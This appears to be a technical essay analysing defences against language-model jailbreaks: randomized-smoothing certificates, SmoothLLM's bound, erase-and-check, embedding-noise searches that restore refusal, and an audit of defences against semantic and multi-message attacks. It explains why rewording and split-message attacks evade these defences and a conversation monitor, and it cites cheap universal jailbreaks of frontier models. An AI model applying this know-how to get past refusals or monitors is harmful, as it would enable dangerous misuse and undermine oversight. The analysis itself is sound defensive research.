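With real-valued inputs, smoothing gives a guarantee against chosen changes as well as random ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input. The smoothed classifier returns the output that the original gives most often on such noisy copies. Suppose the most common output has a share of at least $p_A$, and every other output has at most $p_B$. Then no change to the input shorter than

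$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed output. With only two outputs, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof looks for the classifier that a step of length $d$ would hurt most. This turns out to have a flat boundary perpendicular to the step. For that classifier, the step lowers the share of the top output from $p_A$ to

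$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Ford and colleagues used the same expression to predict how far an image is from the nearest error. For an ordinary classifier, the prediction can fail if the boundary isn't flat. For a smoothed classifier, it is a minimum distance whatever the shape of the original boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

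More noise gives a larger radius within which the classifier's answer provably stays the same, but it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images and provably right on 49% under any change of length up to 0.5. Another, with four times as much noise, was right on 44% and provably right on 12% under any change of length up to 3.

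A defender also has to estimate $p_A$ from samples. Pratap and colleagues calculate that a unanimous vote of $N$ copies shows with standard confidence only that $p_A$ is at least $0.025^{1/N}$. This lower bound exceeds one half only for six or more copies. For ten copies it is 0.69, which would give a radius of half a standard deviation.

The theorem guarantees that the output stays the same, whether or not it is right. If most noisy copies of a jailbroken prompt get an answer rather than a refusal, the theorem guarantees that nearby prompts get an answer too.

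### The guarantee behind SmoothLLM

Characters aren't real numbers, so Robey and colleagues use a different argument. They call an attack string $k$-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Suppose the prompt has $n$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the attack string, and the defence replaces $r$ randomly chosen characters. The probability that one copy stops the attack is

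$$\alpha = \sum_{i \ge k} \frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{n-s}{r-i}}{\binom{n}{r}}\; \beta_i .$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly $i$ of the replacements fall in the attack string. The factor $\beta_i$ is the probability that at least $k$ of those $i$ replacements really change the character, since a random replacement sometimes matches the original. With $N$ copies, the defence succeeds with probability

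$$\sum_{j \ge N/2} \binom{N}{j}\, \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{N-j} .$$

Take a prompt of 200 characters that includes an attack string of 100, with 20 replacements per copy, an alphabet of 100 characters and ten copies:

| $k$ | One copy stops the attack | The vote stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.999% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 57% | 79% |
| 12 | 23% | 5% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% |

On average, ten replacements land in the attack string, so an attack that fails after two replacements almost never survives. An attack that tolerates 29 replacements always survives, because the defence makes only 20. Voting makes the transition between these cases very steep. Extra copies help if a single copy stops the attack more than half the time, but eventually hurt if it does so less than half the time.

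The original paper has the equivalent of $\binom{r}{i}$ where it should have $\binom{s}{i}$. With these numbers, the probabilities from the printed formula sum to about 0.00002 over all $i$ instead of 1, so the defence would almost never work, even for $k = 2$. The paper's plots show high success probabilities, so the mistake seems to be only in the printed formula. Pratap and colleagues repeat the mistake, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the correct formula.

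Their exponential curve shows that real attacks have no sharp cut-off at $k$, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume only that an attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters have changed. This gives a lower bound on $\alpha$ that is $1 - \varepsilon$ times the sum above, without the small correction $\beta_i$. For Llama 2 they choose $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

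That $\varepsilon$ looks too small. If the fitted curve holds down to zero edits, only about 30% of the attack strings worked before any edits. After six edits, about 4.4% of all strings still work, which is 14% of those that originally worked. The 14% is also an average across strings. If 14% of working strings survived every edit and the rest survived none, no number of copies would stop the 14%.

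Erase-and-check gives a guarantee without relying on noise. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the defence rejects the prompt. When an attacker appends a string no longer than the limit, one of the shortened versions is the bare harmful request. The defence therefore detects the attack at least as reliably as the filter detects bare requests, whatever the string. The guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that mixes the attack with the request.

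### Searching for noise that restores refusal

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, add noise to the embedding of a token, often the last one in the prompt, and search for a disturbance that makes the model refuse. If they find one, they treat the prompt as a jailbreak.

When they tried every strength from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05, they could always find one that made the model refuse a jailbroken prompt. The same search on harmless prompts found none. A faster search, which moves the embedding towards a few tokens that had often worked before, produced these attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B:

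| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string chosen by search | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Rewording by a second model | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Automated rewording with many strategies | 60% | 53% | 29% |

The "noise" here is deliberately chosen. The defender searches for the nearest point where the jailbreak's output flips to a refusal, just as an attacker searches for the nearest point where a refusal flips to compliance. The experiment therefore shows that jailbroken prompts have a refusal nearby, but not that random noise would produce one. The faster search also failed on between a third and a half of the prompts from the strongest rewording attack.

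Lin and colleagues found that noise strengths that restored refusal alternated with strengths that had no effect. They had expected weak noise to do nothing, moderate noise to restore refusal and strong noise to produce gibberish. A single flat boundary can't explain the alternation, because a straight line crosses it at most once. The region of successful jailbreaks must have a more complicated shape, although randomness in the responses could account for some of the alternation.

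False alarms occurred on at most 2% of harmless prompts, but the prompts tested were ordinary instructions. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, are probably closer to triggering a refusal and would be a harder test.

### An audit with semantic jailbreaks

Premise 4 holds less well for semantic jailbreaks, which have no fragile string for random edits to damage. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM had a weaker effect on fluent rewordings, lowering their success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

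For their audit, Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and tried six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without any defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts. Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56, so these two models provide most of the information:

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of all six models |
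|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Masking words and letting the model refill them | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Voting over paraphrases | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |

Phi-4's rise from 24 to 38 under SmoothLLM best fits the noise argument. Pratap and colleagues suggest that scrambling characters leaves the role-play intact but disrupts the surface wording that the model learned to refuse. Refusal would then be more fragile than the role-play, the reverse of what happens with attack strings.

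The evidence for this is weak, however. The p-value is about 0.03, and the audit makes 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Success rates also rose under defences that, as described, can only block a prompt, not alter it. DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check, and Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5% under a filter for improbable text that never detected anything. These increases must come from differences between runs or in the judging, and Phi-4's increase could too.

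The average success rate was 13.16% whether erase-and-check removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. We would expect this if the harmful intent runs through the whole prompt. But the audit also reports 91 successful jailbreaks among 283 records in which every shortened version was unsafe, and erase-and-check should have blocked all of those. The audit may have implemented the method differently, so we can infer less from the unchanged success rate.

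Paraphrasing is a more direct test. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed voting over a model's responses to paraphrases of a prompt, rather than to copies with random typing errors, and reported a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than earlier defences. In the audit, jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often with this defence. A faithful paraphrase preserves a jailbreak's effect if that effect comes from the prompt's meaning.

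Noise can still help against semantic jailbreaks. Masking 30% of the tokens and asking the model to fill the gaps halved Granite's failures, a drop too large to attribute to sampling error. Phi-4 seemed to do worse with the same defence, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

### Why independent noise describes rewording poorly

In the mystery novel example, a user replaces "Tell me who the murderer is in the novel" with a teacher's request for a summary of the last chapter, which changes almost every character. Suppose the rewrite requires changing 40 characters to specific others. If noise replaces each character with probability 5%, choosing at random from an alphabet of 100, it makes all 40 changes with probability $0.0005^{40}$, or about one in $10^{132}$. Noise strong enough to change that many characters would normally make the prompt unreadable.

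Rewording also changes features together. A teaching scenario adds a classroom, a polite tone and a legitimate purpose, and may remove several signs of bad intent. Formulas for noise sensitivity assume that each feature flips independently, and the actual sensitivity can be very different when features change together.

Suppose a prompt has all ten features, and compare independent deletion at 5% with two kinds of joint deletion:

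| Change to the prompt | AND of 10 breaks | 7-of-10 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature disappears independently with probability 5% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Four particular features disappear together with probability 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All ten disappear together with probability 5% | 5% | 5% |

Each feature is no more likely to disappear in the last two rows than in the first. But joint changes break the redundant rule about 50 times as often as independent changes do, and break the conjunction only an eighth as often. If real rewordings change features in groups, redundancy protects much less than the independent calculation suggests, and a model can be vulnerable without a long conjunction. Semantic jailbreaks are therefore poor evidence for premise 1.

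Some attacks spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. In the audit, four-message attacks succeeded 42% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message prompt, failed in 76% of conversations. A monitor that scored each conversation as it progressed flagged only 12% of the successful attacks, compared with 15% of the conversations without a jailbreak.

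This attack comes closest of those here to exploiting a conjunction. If a model recognises harm only when several parts of a request appear together, splitting them across messages would hide it. But the model still receives the whole conversation, so the attack may instead work because safety training included few long conversations. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by putting the same parts into one message and into four, keeping the wording as similar as possible.

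### Noise on concepts instead of characters

A defender of premise 4 could reply that the relevant features are the concepts represented inside the model, not characters. A rewording that changes every character might change only two or three of those concepts, which would make it a small disturbance.

Three findings count against this, although it is reasonable. First, successful rewordings don't seem to change internal features independently of one another. In the sparse-autoencoder study of Llama-3.1-8B, they weakened the refusal features much more than the harm features, and random noise would be unlikely to produce such a selective change.

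Second, Lin and colleagues also injected noise into the model's intermediate layers, where we would expect to find concepts. This noise seldom restored refusal, even when it was much stronger, and it worked less well the deeper they injected it. So the fragility of jailbreaks under embedding noise doesn't carry over to noise in the internal representation. However, they tested jailbroken prompts, and premise 4 needs the matching test on ordinary refusals, which nobody seems to have run.

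Third, attackers choose the framings that work. An average over random changes therefore wouldn't describe a jailbreak, even if harmless rewordings did act like independent noise on concepts.

The premise could also become true by definition, because any jailbreak must change something inside the model to change its output. The premise is informative only if it also requires the changes to be small, independent and unselected. An experimenter could test this by asking a language model for several hundred ordinary rewordings of one harmful request, with no instruction to evade refusal, and recording which internal features each rewording removes. If the features disappear independently, the formulas for conditional flip rates should predict how often the tested model answers.

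### Attacks that still work on frontier systems

On the strongest current models, undirected changes rarely succeed, but adaptive attacks still sometimes do, as in Franco's tests of Claude Fable 5.

As Davies reported, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken every model it tried. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the attacks as universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Finding them now takes much longer, but AISI notes that this applies only to certain models and categories of request, such as biological misuse. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

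According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it cost less than $300 to jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Some jailbreaks also transfer between models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast from September 2026, describes attacks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on frontier systems. Even the fragile strings that Robey and colleagues found on Vicuna in 2023 worked on 29% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 6% of requests to GPT-4, though not on Llama 2. An attack can therefore exploit a weakness that several models share even if changing a few of its characters stops it from working.

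It is harder to say how much of the recent improvement comes from separate classifiers. Davies thinks targeted engineering accounts for most of it, and the other evidence is indirect. AISI's gains are concentrated in particular subjects, which would make sense if developers had added safeguards for those subjects, but targeted refusal training could have the same effect. The audit points the other way. It ran six models without any classifier, and four still refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks. Refusal training alone can therefore stop many known attacks, although developers may have trained on some of these public prompts.

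Neither clue gives a number. To get one, a developer would have to run the same attacks on the same model with its classifiers on and off. The result with the classifiers off is the relevant one for the noise argument, because only that result measures the model's own refusal function.
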